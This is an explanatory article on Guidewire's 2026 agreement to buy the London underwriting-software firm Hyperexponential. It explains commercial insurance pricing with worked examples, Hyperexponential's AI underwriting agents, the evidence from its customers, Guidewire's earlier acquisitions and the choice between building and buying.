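# Why Guidewire agreed to buy Hyperexponential in October 2026

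## Guidewire, Hyperexponential and how commercial insurance is underwritten

On 27 October 2026 Guidewire, an American company that makes the software property-and-casualty insurers use to run their business, agreed to buy Hyperexponential, a London company that makes underwriting and pricing software. Claims Journal's *Guidewire Buying UK Insurance AI Firm Hyperexponential* (2026) gave the price as $1.7 billion in cash, plus up to $400 million if revenue reaches agreed targets. The purchase was still pending on 3 December, when 24/7 Wall St.'s *Guidewire Q1 2027* (2026) reported that it was expected to close that month.

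Guidewire and Hyperexponential both sell software to property-and-casualty insurers, which cover property and liability to others rather than life and health. Underwriting is an insurer's decision about whether to take on a risk, on what terms and at what price. Underwriters use Hyperexponential's software to make that decision for business customers, and insurers use Guidewire's main products afterward.

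### From submission to claim

Suppose a furniture manufacturer with two factories wants to insure its buildings, its machinery and the income it would lose after a fire. It goes to a broker, who puts together a submission, the documents a broker sends an insurer to request a quote on a business risk. This is typically an email with attachments: a description of the business, a spreadsheet that lists each building with its construction and replacement value, a history of past claims, and perhaps an engineer's survey. Brokers follow no common format, so submissions for two similar factories can look different. The broker usually sends the same package to several insurers at once.

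At each insurer, an assistant or a junior underwriter reads the submission and checks that the documents are complete, that the insurer covers woodworking, and that no other broker has already submitted the same customer. Staff often retype the details into the next tools they use. Insurers turn away many submissions at this stage, and others go stale because the broker has placed the risk elsewhere before anyone opens the attachments. For brokers, the deal may matter most at this early stage. Snape (2026) wrote in *Faster quotes, faster declines?* that the deal could change what happens to a submission before an underwriter sees it.

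If the submission gets through, an underwriter assesses the risk. The underwriter might check how the factory removes its sawdust, whether a fire in the paint shop would spread to the warehouse, and whether the second site stands on a flood plain. For floods, storms and earthquakes, the insurer may run the addresses through a catastrophe model, a separate program that simulates many thousands of possible years and estimates the average yearly loss.

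The underwriter then rates the risk, which means using a pricing model to calculate a premium from the facts about it. In commercial insurance that model is often a spreadsheet, and actuaries, the statisticians who estimate future claims, build one for each class of business. The underwriter opens a copy, enters the factory's figures and gets a premium, then may adjust it because the site is unusually well run or a competitor is cheaper. Quotes above a certain size need a senior colleague's consent. After receiving the quote, the broker asks what the price would be with a higher deductible (the part of each loss that the customer bears), and the underwriter saves another version of the spreadsheet. This can happen several times.

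When the customer accepts, the work moves into the core system, the software an insurer uses to keep its policies, bill its customers and handle claims. Staff enter the agreed terms, issue the policy and send the invoices. If the manufacturer opens a third site in the spring, they amend the policy there too. If a fire damages the paint shop eight months later, a claims handler opens a file in the core system, checks what the policy covers, sets aside money for the estimated cost and pays the repair bills as they arrive. At renewal, the broker sends a new submission and the process starts again.

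So the insurer ends up with two sets of records. The core system holds the premium, the terms and the claim. Most of the reasoning behind the premium is in inboxes and workbooks, including the model's assumptions on the day, the size of the discount and the reason for it, and earlier versions of the quote. Some insurers also log submissions and quotes in the core system, or keep them in a separate underwriting application. But where underwriters price in spreadsheets, the core system generally receives only the result of the calculation.

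That matters when an actuary wants to know whether last year's discounts were wise. The usual measure is the loss ratio, claims divided by premiums. The core system has both numbers for the whole book of business. But to calculate the ratio for just the factories that got more than 10% off the model's price, somebody first has to find the underwriters' workbooks on a shared drive and match each one to a policy. The insurer may have no usable record of the submissions it declined, although such records would show which business it was losing and to whom.

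### Why a factory has its own price

Insuring a family car involves almost none of this. The driver enters an age, an address, a model of car and a claims history into a web form, and a core system can calculate the premium by itself in seconds from a table of rates. In an invented example, a base premium of $600 might be multiplied by 1.4 for a young driver and by 0.9 for low mileage, giving $756.

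The table works because there are so many cars. Suppose 50,000 customers share one row and 6% of them make a claim in a year, which gives the insurer about 3,000 claims. If claims are independent, the random error in that count is roughly its square root, about 55, or less than 2% of the total. One year of data is therefore enough to price the row closely. The insurer will be wrong about individual drivers, but the errors largely cancel.

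Insurers cover far fewer factories. One might insure 40 woodworking plants, each with a chance of one in 200 of a serious fire in any year. Over ten years it should expect two fires, with a random error of about 1.4, or 70%. It would have about a one in seven chance of seeing no fires in that decade. The insurer therefore cannot work out the right price from its own history alone. The plants also carry different risks, since one might have sprinklers throughout and another might store solvents next to the boiler.

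The underwriter starts from whatever statistics exist and adjusts them for this plant. Suppose that gives expected claims of $90,000 a year, and the insurer needs 40% of the premium for its expenses and profit. The premium is then 90,000 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or $150,000, and the expected loss ratio is 60%. If the underwriter has misjudged the sprinklers and expected claims are really $135,000, the expected loss ratio is 90%, and the insurer should expect to lose money on the policy after expenses. With only 40 plants insured, a few such mistakes can make the whole class unprofitable.

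Ships are harder still to price. The price depends on the vessel's age and condition, the owner's safety record, the cargo and the waters where the ship trades, which can become more dangerous within a week if war breaks out along the route. One loss may run to tens of millions of dollars, so insurers commonly share the risk of insuring a ship. At Lloyd's of London, a marketplace built around such sharing, a lead insurer sets the price and terms, and others each take a percentage of the risk.

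Insurers group such business under commercial and specialty lines, which cover insurance sold to businesses, including unusual or large risks that underwriters price one by one. Not every commercial policy needs individual pricing. A hairdresser's premium, like a car's, usually comes from a table, because there are many hairdressers and none is likely to cost the insurer $50 million. Individual pricing becomes worth the expense as risks get larger and more unusual.

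### Guidewire

Guidewire was founded in 2001, is based in San Mateo, California, and trades on the New York Stock Exchange. Its three best-known products cover the later steps in the furniture maker's story. Insurers issue, amend and renew policies in PolicyCenter, send invoices and collect premiums through BillingCenter, and handle losses from first report to final payment in ClaimCenter. They can buy the products together or separately.

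To replace a core system, an insurer has to move its policies and years of claims files, rebuild the connections to its other software and retrain its staff, and the project can take years. Insurers rarely do this, so a supplier that wins a customer tends to keep it for a long time. Other software companies then need their products to connect to that supplier's system. In August 2026 Guidewire reported more than 1,700 successful projects and advertised a marketplace with hundreds of applications from partners. More than 570 property-and-casualty insurers in 44 countries use its software, according to Claims Journal.

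For most of its history, Guidewire licensed software that insurers ran on their own machines. It now mainly sells subscriptions to a cloud version that it runs and updates. Existing customers are switching too. Under a long-term agreement that Guidewire (2026) announced in February, the Japanese insurance group Sompo will move its on-premises Guidewire applications to the cloud platform and add new ones there. 24/7 Wall St. reported that in the quarter to the end of October 2026, subscription and support revenue rose 29% from a year earlier, while revenue from licenses and from services fell. Total revenue rose about 15%.

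Because one line of Guidewire's revenue is growing while others shrink, its investors watch annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of the subscription and similar contracts in force on a given date. A three-year subscription worth $6 million in total adds $2 million to ARR from the day it takes effect. A one-off fee for installing the software adds nothing. Since ARR doesn't measure money received over a period, it can exceed reported revenue when a company is signing new business quickly.

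StockStory's *GWRE Q2 Deep Dive* (2026) put Guidewire's ARR at $1.24 billion at the end of fiscal 2026, which ended in July 2026. That was about a fifth more than a year earlier. It averages just under $2.2 million across about 570 insurers, though a global group will pay far more than a small regional insurer. By the end of October, ARR had reached $1.26 billion.

Companies often state changes in a growth rate in basis points. One basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so a rise in growth from 15% to 16.5% is 150 basis points. On ARR of $1.24 billion, 100 basis points of growth are worth $12.4 million a year.

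It also matters whether growth is organic, meaning it comes from a company's own sales, or inorganic, meaning it comes from adding the revenue of a business the company has bought. If a company with $100 million of ARR signs $10 million of new contracts and buys a business with $5 million of ARR in the same year, its ARR grows 15%, of which ten percentage points are organic and five are inorganic. The next year's starting figure of $115 million already includes the purchased business, so the company can count that business's sales to new customers as organic.

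Guidewire expects the purchase of Hyperexponential to add at least 650 basis points of inorganic ARR growth in fiscal 2027 (August 2026 to July 2027) and at least 150 basis points a year of organic growth from fiscal 2028. Both figures appear in secwatch.observer's *Guidewire to acquire hyperexponential for $1.7B cash, up to $400M contingent* (2026), a summary of Guidewire's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The inorganic growth depends largely on contracts that Hyperexponential already has, while the organic growth requires the combined company to keep selling.

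### Hyperexponential

Amrit Santhirasenan and Michael Johnson founded Hyperexponential in 2017, and Santhirasenan is its chief executive. The company writes its name without a capital and often shortens it to hx. Its main product replaces the pricing workbook with a shared platform where actuaries build models and underwriters use them to price individual risks.

The company is strongest among UK insurers of commercial and specialty lines. Many London insurers price ships, factories and more unusual risks one at a time, so scattered workbooks cause more problems for them than for an insurer that sells mostly car policies. Hyperexponential's named customers include the British insurer Aviva, the German insurer HDI and Conduit Re, a Bermuda reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers).

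Hyperexponential says its software is used in underwriting decisions covering more than $75 billion in commercial premiums a year, according to EconoTimes' *Guidewire Agrees to Buy hyperexponential for Up to $2.1 Billion* (2026). The figure indicates how much business insurers entrust to the software. Policyholders pay those premiums to the insurers, and Hyperexponential's own income is far smaller. Before the deal, Hyperexponential was already in Guidewire's partner program as a technology supplier.

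Hyperexponential had raised nearly $90 million from investors, including $73 million in a round it announced on 11 January 2024. Battery Ventures, an American technology investor, led that round, and Andreessen Horowitz and Highland Europe also took part. Guidewire's cash price is about nineteen times the total Hyperexponential had raised.

The headline of the 2024 announcement, *hyperexponential Raises $73m Series B to Expand Its Mission-Critical Insurance Pricing Platform* (Quantisnow, 2024), called the product a pricing platform. By October 2026, secwatch.observer described it as an "AI-native underwriting and pricing platform". The broader label also covers the work before pricing, when an underwriter reads the submission and decides whether the risk is worth quoting.

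## How Hyperexponential's software turns a submission into a price

Hyperexponential began with the pricing model and later added software for the work before and after pricing. Its original product, hx Renew, is the shared platform that replaces pricing workbooks. Lloyd's, whose start-up program included Hyperexponential, lists monitoring rate changes and projected loss ratios among Renew's uses. Conduit Re adopted the software when it opened for business at the end of 2020.

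The AI features are more recent. In 2025, Hyperexponential released a set of AI agents and Portfolio Intelligence, which analyzes all of an insurer's policies together. That September it launched Triage, which ranks submissions (Hyperexponential, 2025). In July 2026 it introduced hyperoperator, an agent meant to carry a submission through several steps in a row. Most of the evidence from customers concerns the older model-building functions, which the company now sells as Calculation Engines.

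### Reading and ranking submissions

When the furniture manufacturer's broker sends its email, the software first has to turn the attachments into a record with named fields, such as the address, construction and replacement value of each building. Renew's users could type in these details or connect Renew to other companies' software. Hyperexponential's *Our latest headlines and announcements* lists a partnership with Cytora in 2023 and an integration with Send in 2024. Both firms make products that handle submissions. Hyperexponential now has its own Ingestion Agent, which extracts, structures and enriches the data, according to AAIS, an American association that serves insurers. Hyperexponential also advertises that its software can read ACORD forms, which are standard in American insurance, and bordereaux, which are spreadsheets that list many policies or claims.

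Some extraction errors are easy to spot. If a spreadsheet gives values in thousands and the software misses that, a $12 million factory appears as a $12,000 one. It is harder to spot an error when an engineer's survey reports sprinklers in the main hall only, but the record has just a yes-or-no field for sprinklers. If the agent enters "yes", every later step will be based on a fully sprinklered factory. An assistant who compares the record with the survey would catch this, but the more attachments the assistant has to read, the less time the software saves.

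Triage then compares the record with the insurer's appetite, meaning the kinds of risk the insurer wants to take on, and ranks submissions in a queue. The underwriter chooses which ones to open. Without a ranking, underwriters often work in order of arrival. Triage uses the same pricing models as the final quote, so an underwriter can send the broker an indicative price within minutes and doesn't have to enter the data again later.

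The ranking depends on whether the insurer sorts submissions by their odds of becoming policies or by their expected profit. Hyperexponential's *The latest from hx* features a November 2026 post titled "Sort the queue on economics, not on odds". Suppose one submission has a 50% chance of becoming a policy that earns $2,000, and another has a 10% chance of becoming one that earns $30,000. Sorting by odds puts the first on top, even though its expected profit is $1,000 and the second's is $3,000.

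Mistakes at this step are hard to discover because an insurer eventually sees the claims on policies it sold but learns nothing about submissions nobody opened. If its rules rank all woodworking businesses lower after one bad year, a well-protected factory can sit at the bottom of the queue until the broker goes elsewhere. The insurer could test its rules by having underwriters open a random sample of low-ranked submissions. Ranking submissions would also give brokers the faster declines mentioned in Snape's headline.

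### Assessing the risk

The underwriter now needs to turn the record into the values the pricing model takes. *hx Live London 2026* (Camps, 2026) describes how Hyperexponential's staff demonstrated this step at a customer event in July. The underwriter's screen combined AI research on the customer with data from outside suppliers, the pricing calculations and information about the insurer's other policies. For the factory, the screen could show flood maps for both sites, the output of a catastrophe model and news reports of past fires.

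The underwriter still has to judge what the material means, such as whether the sawdust extraction, which the survey may describe in detail, justifies a lower price. An AI agent can also make mistakes in its research, such as attributing a fire to the manufacturer when it happened at a company with a similar name. And a search will not find a problem that nobody has written about, such as a careless night shift.

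### Building and releasing a pricing model

Actuaries build the model before the submission arrives. They start from past claims and assumptions about future ones, and often rewrite an existing spreadsheet in the programming language Python. They can also use Python to write rules about which risks the insurer wants to cover and what its underwriters may approve, according to Hyperexponential's *Insurance Rating & Calculation Engine*.

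A new version is reviewed and tested before release. Underwriters, connected systems and AI agents all use the current approved version. This addresses an old problem with workbooks, where an underwriter who saved a copy in March may still be pricing from it in June, after the actuaries have raised the fire rate.

AI has changed this step too. Insurance Times reported the launch of a virtual assistant that helps actuaries write model code. In July 2025, PropertyCasualty360 reported that Aviva was leading the beta test of a newer tool, the Actuarial Agent, inside Renew. By October 2026, Hyperexponential was telling actuaries that they could review, approve and release a model change on the same day.

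A mistake in a centrally released model affects every underwriter who uses that version, whereas a mistake in one underwriter's workbook affects only that underwriter's quotes. If someone enters a 4% chance of fire as 0.4%, all of them will quote about a tenth of the right price until somebody notices. The faster an insurer releases changes, the more it relies on its tests and on the colleague who reviews the code. Better software also can't supply missing claims data, so an insurer that covers only 40 woodworking plants will still be unsure how often they burn.

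### Rating, and the effect of a 10% discount

In rating, the most mechanical step, the approved model calculates a premium from the underwriter's values. In *Meet hyperoperator*, Wilson called the Calculation Engines deterministic, meaning that the same inputs and model version always give the same price. This consistency matters when AI agents are involved because a language model can give different answers to the same question. In Hyperexponential's design, an agent can collect the inputs and pass them on, but the pricing model does the calculation.

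A small joinery workshop might have a 4% chance each year of a fire that would cost the insurer $500,000. Ignoring other claims, the expected loss is 0.04 × $500,000, or $20,000 a year. If the insurer sets aside 35% of the premium for expenses and profit, the other 65% has to cover the expected loss, so the premium is $20,000 ÷ 0.65, or $30,769.

The broker reports a cheaper competitor, and the underwriter takes 10% off:

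| | Model's price | After the discount |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | $30,769 | $27,692 |
| Expected claims | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Left for expenses and profit | $10,769 | $7,692 |
| Expected loss ratio | 65% | 72.2% |

The discount doesn't change the chance of a fire, so it comes entirely out of the money for expenses and profit. Suppose expenses take $7,692, or 25% of the original premium, and profit takes the other 10%. If expenses stay the same in dollars, the discount removes the whole profit. In practice, the broker's commission would fall slightly with the premium.

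Insurers have names for these stages. Li's *Simplifying commercial property insurance pricing using UnderwriteIQ™ for granular insights and transparency* divides the final price into technical, corporate and offered premiums, each derived from the one before. In the example, the technical premium is $30,769 and the offered premium is $27,692, with no corporate adjustment between them. An insurer that keeps only the offered premium can't tell afterward whether the underwriter gave a discount or the model produced a low price.

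Claims will take a long time to show the difference. The workshop has a 96% chance of going a year without a fire, in which case the policy looks profitable at either price. Even with 1,000 identical workshops, one year of claims would not be enough. The insurer should expect 40 fires among them, but random variation would typically shift that number by about six if the fires are independent. That variation moves the loss ratio by about ten percentage points in either direction, more than the 7.2 points that the discounts add. A record of the discounts shows those 7.2 points on the day the underwriters send the quotes.

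Bodoff (2008), writing for the Society of Actuaries, recommended that insurers calculate a target premium for every policy and track the ratio of actual to target premium over time. The discounted workshop's ratio is 0.90. This method also detects changes that a comparison with last year's premium would miss. Suppose the workshop had paid the full $30,769 and renews at the same price, but the insurer now needs 40% of premium for expenses and profit. The price hasn't changed, but the target has risen to $33,333, so the ratio has fallen from 1.00 to 0.92.

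Hyperexponential's software can store the model's price and the underwriter's changes to it. According to the company's *Underwriting & Decisioning Platform*, the software also applies authority limits automatically and keeps an audit trail of each decision. For example, an insurer might let a junior underwriter offer a 10% discount without approval but require a senior colleague to approve 15%. The software would hold the quote with the larger discount until the colleague responded.

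The record's usefulness still depends on what underwriters enter. An actuary learns very little from a reason such as "market conditions". An underwriter can also lower the price by changing the inputs, for example by rating the workshop's fire protection as excellent instead of average. The database then shows a policy sold at the model's full price. To detect this, the insurer would have to compare the inputs with the survey, or check whether some underwriters rate fire protection as excellent far more often than their colleagues do.

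### From one price to the whole portfolio

Once quotes and discounts are in one database, actuaries can analyze them without collecting workbooks from a shared drive. Some of Renew's customers were doing this before Hyperexponential added the AI features. Stuart Quinlan, deputy chief executive of Conduit Re, said in Insurance Journal (2023) that his company could combine its pricing data by line of business and use it to create development factors, which estimate how much reported claims will grow before insurers settle them.

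Portfolio Intelligence is Hyperexponential's product for this kind of analysis. Its first feature, Batch Rating, runs a new version of a pricing model on policies the insurer has already sold. If the actuaries raise their estimate of the annual chance of a fire in a joinery from 4% to 5%, the expected loss on the workshop rises to $25,000 and the model's price to $38,462. The workshop is paying 72% of that price, so its expected loss ratio is now 90.3%. The same calculation across every policy shows where the insurer most needs to raise prices at renewal.

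Hyperexponential's *Introducing Batch Rating* reports that one customer repriced 1,000 policies in under a minute, a job that previously took more than two and a half hours. Managers can also use Portfolio Intelligence to test a price change before releasing it and to monitor whether too many insured buildings are in one place. Hyperexponential's *Portfolio & Profitability Management* contrasts these continuously updated figures with those in separate reporting systems that receive an extract once a month.

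Expected loss ratios come from the pricing model, though, so errors in the model make them wrong too. If the true chance of a fire is 5% and the model uses 4%, a portfolio sold entirely at the model's price will show an expected loss ratio of 65% when the real one is about 81%. Insurers can only discover the error from claims, which they handle in the core system. Hyperexponential tells insurers that its software is used earlier in the process and that their policy system remains the official record. To compare predicted losses with actual ones, an insurer therefore has to connect the two systems or move the data by hand.

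### Hyperoperator

In the steps described so far, a person moves the submission along. Hyperoperator is an agent meant to take over that work. The insurer lays out its stages and review points in a tool called Workflow Builder, and the agent works through them, using the pricing models for calculations and specialist agents for narrower tasks such as reading attachments.

Insurers choose how much of the work to leave to hyperoperator. Wilson wrote that the agent could produce a quote without an underwriter for a renewal with few changes, where underwriters have already approved the standard price increase. For a risk outside those limits, it prepares the file and stops for a decision. Underwriters can also ask it questions, such as what the insurer would have charged for the same risk six months ago, and it can monitor the portfolio between submissions.

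These settings affect who is likely to catch an error. An underwriter who reviews the file may notice that the sprinklers cover only one hall. If the quote goes straight to the broker, the price will reflect the mistake. Hyperexponential's software logs every action and every use of data, which helps staff reconstruct what happened, but they first need a reason to check the log.

In an on-stage demonstration at its launch on 8 July 2026, hyperoperator priced a cyber insurance submission in under three minutes, with no manual data entry. Hyperexponential reported the time but no error rate, which a single demonstration can't establish. The company planned a controlled rollout for later in the year, while Camps said one was already under way with selected customers. The specialist agents were in use before then.

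Marcus Ryu, a co-founder of Guidewire, endorsed the product at its launch. He is now a partner at Battery Ventures, which had invested in Hyperexponential. Ryu argued that most AI in underwriting stops after reading and routing submissions, which he put at the first 20% of the work, and that the hard part is connecting AI to pricing and controls. The 20% is a rough figure from someone with a financial interest, but reading and routing do come first. Many AI products can read an email, whereas each insurer has its own pricing models and record of past decisions.

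### What customers have reported

The best-documented customer result is several years old and predates the AI features. In October 2023, Hyperexponential announced that the Aviva team that insures large companies and specialty risks had built 20 pricing models in nine months with Renew. Underwriters could create a policy in under ten minutes, down from more than an hour. With the old Excel tools, they had needed 20 to 30 minutes just to open the software and download the data. These figures are Hyperexponential's own and compare one team before and after it switched to Renew.

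Hyperexponential (2026) reported in June that it had delivered 13 pricing tools in 13 weeks at Allianz Commercial, the part of the German insurer Allianz that covers businesses. That is one a week, compared with roughly one every two weeks at Aviva. The software may have improved since the Aviva project, but Allianz may also have needed simpler tools or had more people building them. The announcement included no figures for quoting times or claims.

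Hyperexponential also reports that Conduit Re prices about 85% of its business with the software, which is good evidence that a reinsurer relies on it. But Conduit Re has used the software since it opened, so there is no earlier period for comparison. Hyperexponential's *Rising Edge*, about another new insurance business, describes finishing a first model in three months as a fourfold acceleration. It compares this with the 12 to 18 months it says insurers typically take to build systems from scratch, but the company doesn't give a source for that range.

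Hyperexponential's *Underwriting Platform* advertises a "2-3%" improvement in loss ratio, the result insurers care about most, but doesn't describe a study behind it. The figure could mean percentage points, which would take a loss ratio of 65% down to 62% or 63%, or a percentage of the ratio itself, which would take it down only to about 63% or 64%. Hyperexponential's *Transform your pricing with hx Renew*, a brochure on Guidewire's marketplace, gives a larger figure of three to six points off the combined ratio (claims plus expenses, divided by premiums), but presents it as a target for customers rather than a result.

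Changes in the market can easily produce effects of this size, and there was no comparison group to rule them out. If prices across the market rise 5% while claims stay the same, a loss ratio of 65% falls to 61.9% whatever software the insurer uses. Softening prices, which Wilson described in commercial insurance in 2026, could instead hide a real benefit in a before-and-after comparison. Insurers that replace their pricing software may also hire actuaries and clean up their data. A supplier also tends to publicize the customers who did well.

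The time savings are easier to believe than the improvement in loss ratios, because no change in the insurance market would cut the time to create a policy from an hour to ten minutes. Faster spreadsheets or a simpler process might also have saved Aviva some of that time, though. To test the effect on loss ratios, an insurer could introduce the software in a randomly chosen half of its lines of business and compare them with the half that don't have it yet. It would need several years of claims to detect a difference of two or three points, for the same reason that one year of data from 1,000 workshops isn't enough to detect a 10% discount.

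### What the $75 billion measures

The workshop's full $27,692 premium can count toward Hyperexponential's figure of more than $75 billion a year, because the insurer used the software to price the policy. Hyperexponential itself earns only the fee that the insurer pays for the software.

Guidewire's growth forecast illustrates the difference. The 650 basis points that secwatch.observer reported equal about $81 million on Guidewire's ARR of $1.24 billion, or around 11 cents for every $100 of the $75 billion in premium.

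Hyperexponential has worded the claim in several ways. An older version of its website referred to more than $45 billion of premium "contracted through hx Renew annually", which ties the figure to policies that insurers priced in the software. The announcement of Triage in September 2025 mentioned insurers "processing over $45B" a year, which could be read as all the premium those insurers collect. The July 2026 wording, about underwriting decisions across more than $75 billion, is closer to the older version. None of these wordings shows how much the software contributed to each decision, since an underwriter may have accepted the model's price or seen it and charged something quite different.

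The total could also count some money twice. If an insurer collects $150,000 from a factory and pays $50,000 of it to a reinsurer, and both companies price with Hyperexponential's software, adding up their premiums gives $200,000.

Hyperexponential reported that the figure had risen 66% in a year, from $45 billion. That suggests much wider use, though a few large customers can account for much of it. Allianz Commercial alone collected about €17.3 billion in premiums in 2025, and by June 2026 Hyperexponential had deployed its software across that insurer's priority lines of business.

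## Guidewire's earlier underwriting products and why it chose to buy

Hyperexponential is at least the fifth company Guidewire has agreed to buy since 2016 to help insurers with underwriting decisions. Earlier purchases included FirstBest, which organized underwriters' work; Cyence, which modeled cyber and other new risks; Quantee, which made pricing software; and ProNavigator, which searched insurers' internal guidance. Guidewire could instead have built more of its own software or remained Hyperexponential's partner.

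### FirstBest and Cyence

In August 2016, Guidewire agreed to buy FirstBest Systems, a Massachusetts company that made software for managing underwriters' work, including submissions, risk analysis and collaboration with colleagues and agents (Guidewire, 2016). Guidewire wanted the software for insurers in the United States and Canada that wrote complex commercial, specialty and workers' compensation policies. It said their underwriters could spend much of the day gathering information from different tools. For the furniture manufacturer, an underwriter could have used the software to keep the engineer's survey and a senior colleague's comments in one file.

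Guidewire didn't disclose what it paid for FirstBest and expected the purchase to have no material effect on its fiscal 2017 results, which suggests the deal was small. It later sold the software as Guidewire Underwriting Management. The purchase announcement didn't describe any tool for building pricing models, so an insurer could have organized its files with FirstBest and still calculated premiums in spreadsheets. Marcus Ryu, who was Guidewire's chief executive when it bought FirstBest, argued in 2026 that reading and routing submissions is the easy part of underwriting.

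Ryu also led the much larger purchase of Cyence in October 2017. Guidewire (2017) put the price at about $275 million, or $265 million after subtracting Cyence's cash. It planned to pay about $140 million of the $265 million in cash and the rest with 1.6 million new shares, which implies roughly $78 a share. About 260,000 of the shares, worth some $20 million, depended on retention and operating milestones.

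Cyence collected data from across the internet and used machine learning to estimate risks with little claims history, such as cyberattacks and damage to a company's reputation. A single cyber event can also hit many customers at once, which joinery fires rarely do. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a computer outage that costs the insurer $100,000. Expected claims are $1 million a year. If the outages are independent, actual claims will typically be within a few hundred thousand dollars of that. If all 1,000 companies rely on the same cloud provider and fail together, the insurer pays $100 million in one year out of 100 and nothing in the rest.

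An underwriter who knows only each company's own risk can't see that difference, so Cyence also modeled the links between companies. Guidewire kept the Cyence name and continued to sell its cyber risk models. The models helped insurers estimate losses from a few new kinds of risk, but they didn't give underwriters software for pricing insurance on a factory or a ship.

### ProNavigator

ProNavigator is a search tool for an insurer's own knowledge. An underwriter could ask, for example, whether the insurer accepts workshops that spray-paint indoors, and get the relevant passage from its underwriting guidelines. Guidewire (2025) agreed to buy ProNavigator in October 2025 and expected to complete the purchase by the end of January 2026. It didn't state a price. Coverager's *Guidewire to acquire ProNavigator* put ProNavigator's disclosed funding at about $13.5 million, less than a sixth of what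 Hyperexponential had raised.

Guidewire planned to build ProNavigator's search into its products for underwriters, claims staff and brokers. A good answer about spray-painting saves time and may prevent a mistake, but the underwriter still has to work out the premium. ProNavigator had 34 insurance customers. Twelve of them also used Guidewire, so Guidewire might sell its other products to the remaining 22.

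Before Guidewire bought ProNavigator, the company had taken part in Insurtech Vanguards, Guidewire's program for young insurance-technology companies. Hyperexponential was also a partner before Guidewire agreed to buy it. Such programs let Guidewire see how a product works with its own software and which customers want it. Guidewire may have used them partly to look for companies to buy, though two cases are weak evidence for that.

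### Quantee and PricingCenter

Guidewire's closest earlier purchase to Hyperexponential's business was Quantee, a Polish maker of pricing software that it bought in 2025. Guidewire used Quantee's technology to develop PricingCenter, where actuaries and product managers build pricing models, test rate changes and put new rates into effect.

Car insurance shows what such a test involves. In the earlier example, a young driver paid $840, the base premium of $600 multiplied by 1.4. Suppose the insurer has 10,000 such drivers and expects each to cost $650 in claims. That leaves $1.9 million for expenses and profit. If the actuaries raise the multiplier to 1.5, the premium becomes $900 and each driver who stays contributes $250 instead of $190. The change pays off as long as fewer than 2,400 drivers leave for a competitor. With 10,000 drivers and a history of earlier price changes, the insurer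 can estimate fairly well how many will leave.

It can't do the same for 40 woodworking plants, because few of them renew in any month, each has its own broker and an underwriter negotiates each price. Judging by the kind of pricing involved, PricingCenter's methods look best suited to cars, homes and small businesses such as hairdressers. An insurer could put a pricing model for factories into this type of software, but it would get less from the statistical tools and would need other ways to handle the underwriter's adjustments.

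The table compares Guidewire's products before the deal with Hyperexponential's.

| Task | Guidewire before the deal | Hyperexponential |
|---|---|---|
| Organize submissions | Software from FirstBest | Ingestion Agent |
| Rank submissions using the pricing model | Nothing similar among the four purchases | Triage |
| Build and release pricing models | PricingCenter | Calculation Engines |
| Test new rates on existing policies | PricingCenter | Batch Rating |
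| Price one unusual risk and record the reasons for any discount | Parts of the work, in separate products | Main strength |
| Issue policies and handle claims | PolicyCenter and ClaimCenter | None |

Guidewire's products overlap with Hyperexponential's mostly in the actuaries' work, and have a gap in underwriting large commercial risks, where the submission, the model's price and the negotiated discount need to be in the same record. Guidewire had bought software for some of these tasks, but at different times and from companies that had designed it separately.

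Guidewire also lacked customers in this part of the market. It had bought FirstBest to serve insurers in the United States and Canada, and ProNavigator's customers were in those two countries. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Guidewire to buy hyperexponential for USD $1.7 billion* that Guidewire expected the deal to expand its reach in commercial and specialty underwriting. If Guidewire had built a product with all of Hyperexponential's functions, it would still have started without Hyperexponential's customers in the London market.

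### What Guidewire has said about combining the products

Guidewire (2026) wrote in its release on the deal that buying Hyperexponential would position it to lead a move to "agentic underwriting", its term for AI agents that assess, price and help decide on risks alongside underwriters and actuaries. Santhirasenan, Hyperexponential's chief executive, promised insight "from submission to bind" (when the insurance is put into force) and from individual risks to the whole portfolio.

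These statements describe a goal but not a product plan. Lagonsin's account of the announcement and the summaries of the filing by EconoTimes and secwatch.observer don't mention PricingCenter or explain how Guidewire will combine it with Hyperexponential's software. An insurer choosing pricing software in December 2026 therefore had little evidence of which product Guidewire would develop further.

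Many insurers sell both high-volume policies and policies that underwriters price one by one, and customers can move between them. A bakery with one shop might get its premium from a table, then need an underwriter after it opens a factory and buys a fleet of vans. The simplest arrangement would be to keep PricingCenter for the high-volume policies and Hyperexponential for the individually priced ones, but an insurer's actuaries may then have to maintain the fire rate in both systems.

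Guidewire could instead merge the two and give actuaries one tool for every line. That would avoid the duplicate work but take longer, and some customers would have to move their models. It could also retire one product, but it seems unlikely to retire Hyperexponential's, at least for commercial insurance, because it is paying $1.7 billion for the company.

### The case for building

Guidewire was already developing much of the technology it would have needed to build the missing functions itself. It had PricingCenter for pricing models, and in August 2026 it introduced Qusar, a release for building and controlling AI agents. It also claims to have the largest research and development team in its industry. If it had built those functions itself, it could have designed them around PolicyCenter from the start and avoided a second pricing product.

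If a software engineer costs $300,000 a year, the $1.7 billion price would pay for a team of 500, at $150 million a year, for more than 11 years. Guidewire probably could have written comparable software for less, so the price only makes sense if it is also paying for things that are harder to build, such as customers, experienced staff and a product that large insurers already trust.

The main argument against Guidewire building its own product is the time it would take. Hyperexponential has spent years working with actuaries on unusual risks. Guidewire would first have to match its product and then persuade insurers to switch. Aviva's team took nine months to build its first 20 models in Renew, and at the same pace it would need another nine to rebuild them elsewhere. Actuaries can probably reuse some of the Python code, but they would still have to test every model again. An insurer might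 not redo that work for a product that is only slightly better.

Guidewire had considered this choice before. When it bought FirstBest in 2016, its vice president for strategy, Neil Betteridge, said that more focus on the underwriter was "already a major theme on our roadmap" and that the purchase would speed up the work. In 2026 Guidewire agreed to buy Hyperexponential for the same group of users. Its earlier products may not have won enough of the market, or the task may have changed, since nobody in 2016 was selling insurers an AI agent that could take a submission through to a quote. The available evidence fits both explanations.

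In the statement Lagonsin quoted, Mike Rosenbaum, Guidewire's chief executive, said no other company's passion for insurance, technical ambition and vision for AI matched Guidewire's as closely as Hyperexponential's did. That is a reason to prefer Hyperexponential to another company, but he didn't directly address why Guidewire chose to buy a company instead of writing its own software.

### The case for continuing the alliance

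Under the existing alliance, part of Guidewire's PartnerConnect program, an insurer can buy both companies' products and connect them, while each company remains independent. Guidewire doesn't have to pay $1.7 billion, borrow money or decide what to do with PricingCenter. If another company releases a better underwriting product, Guidewire can work with that company too.

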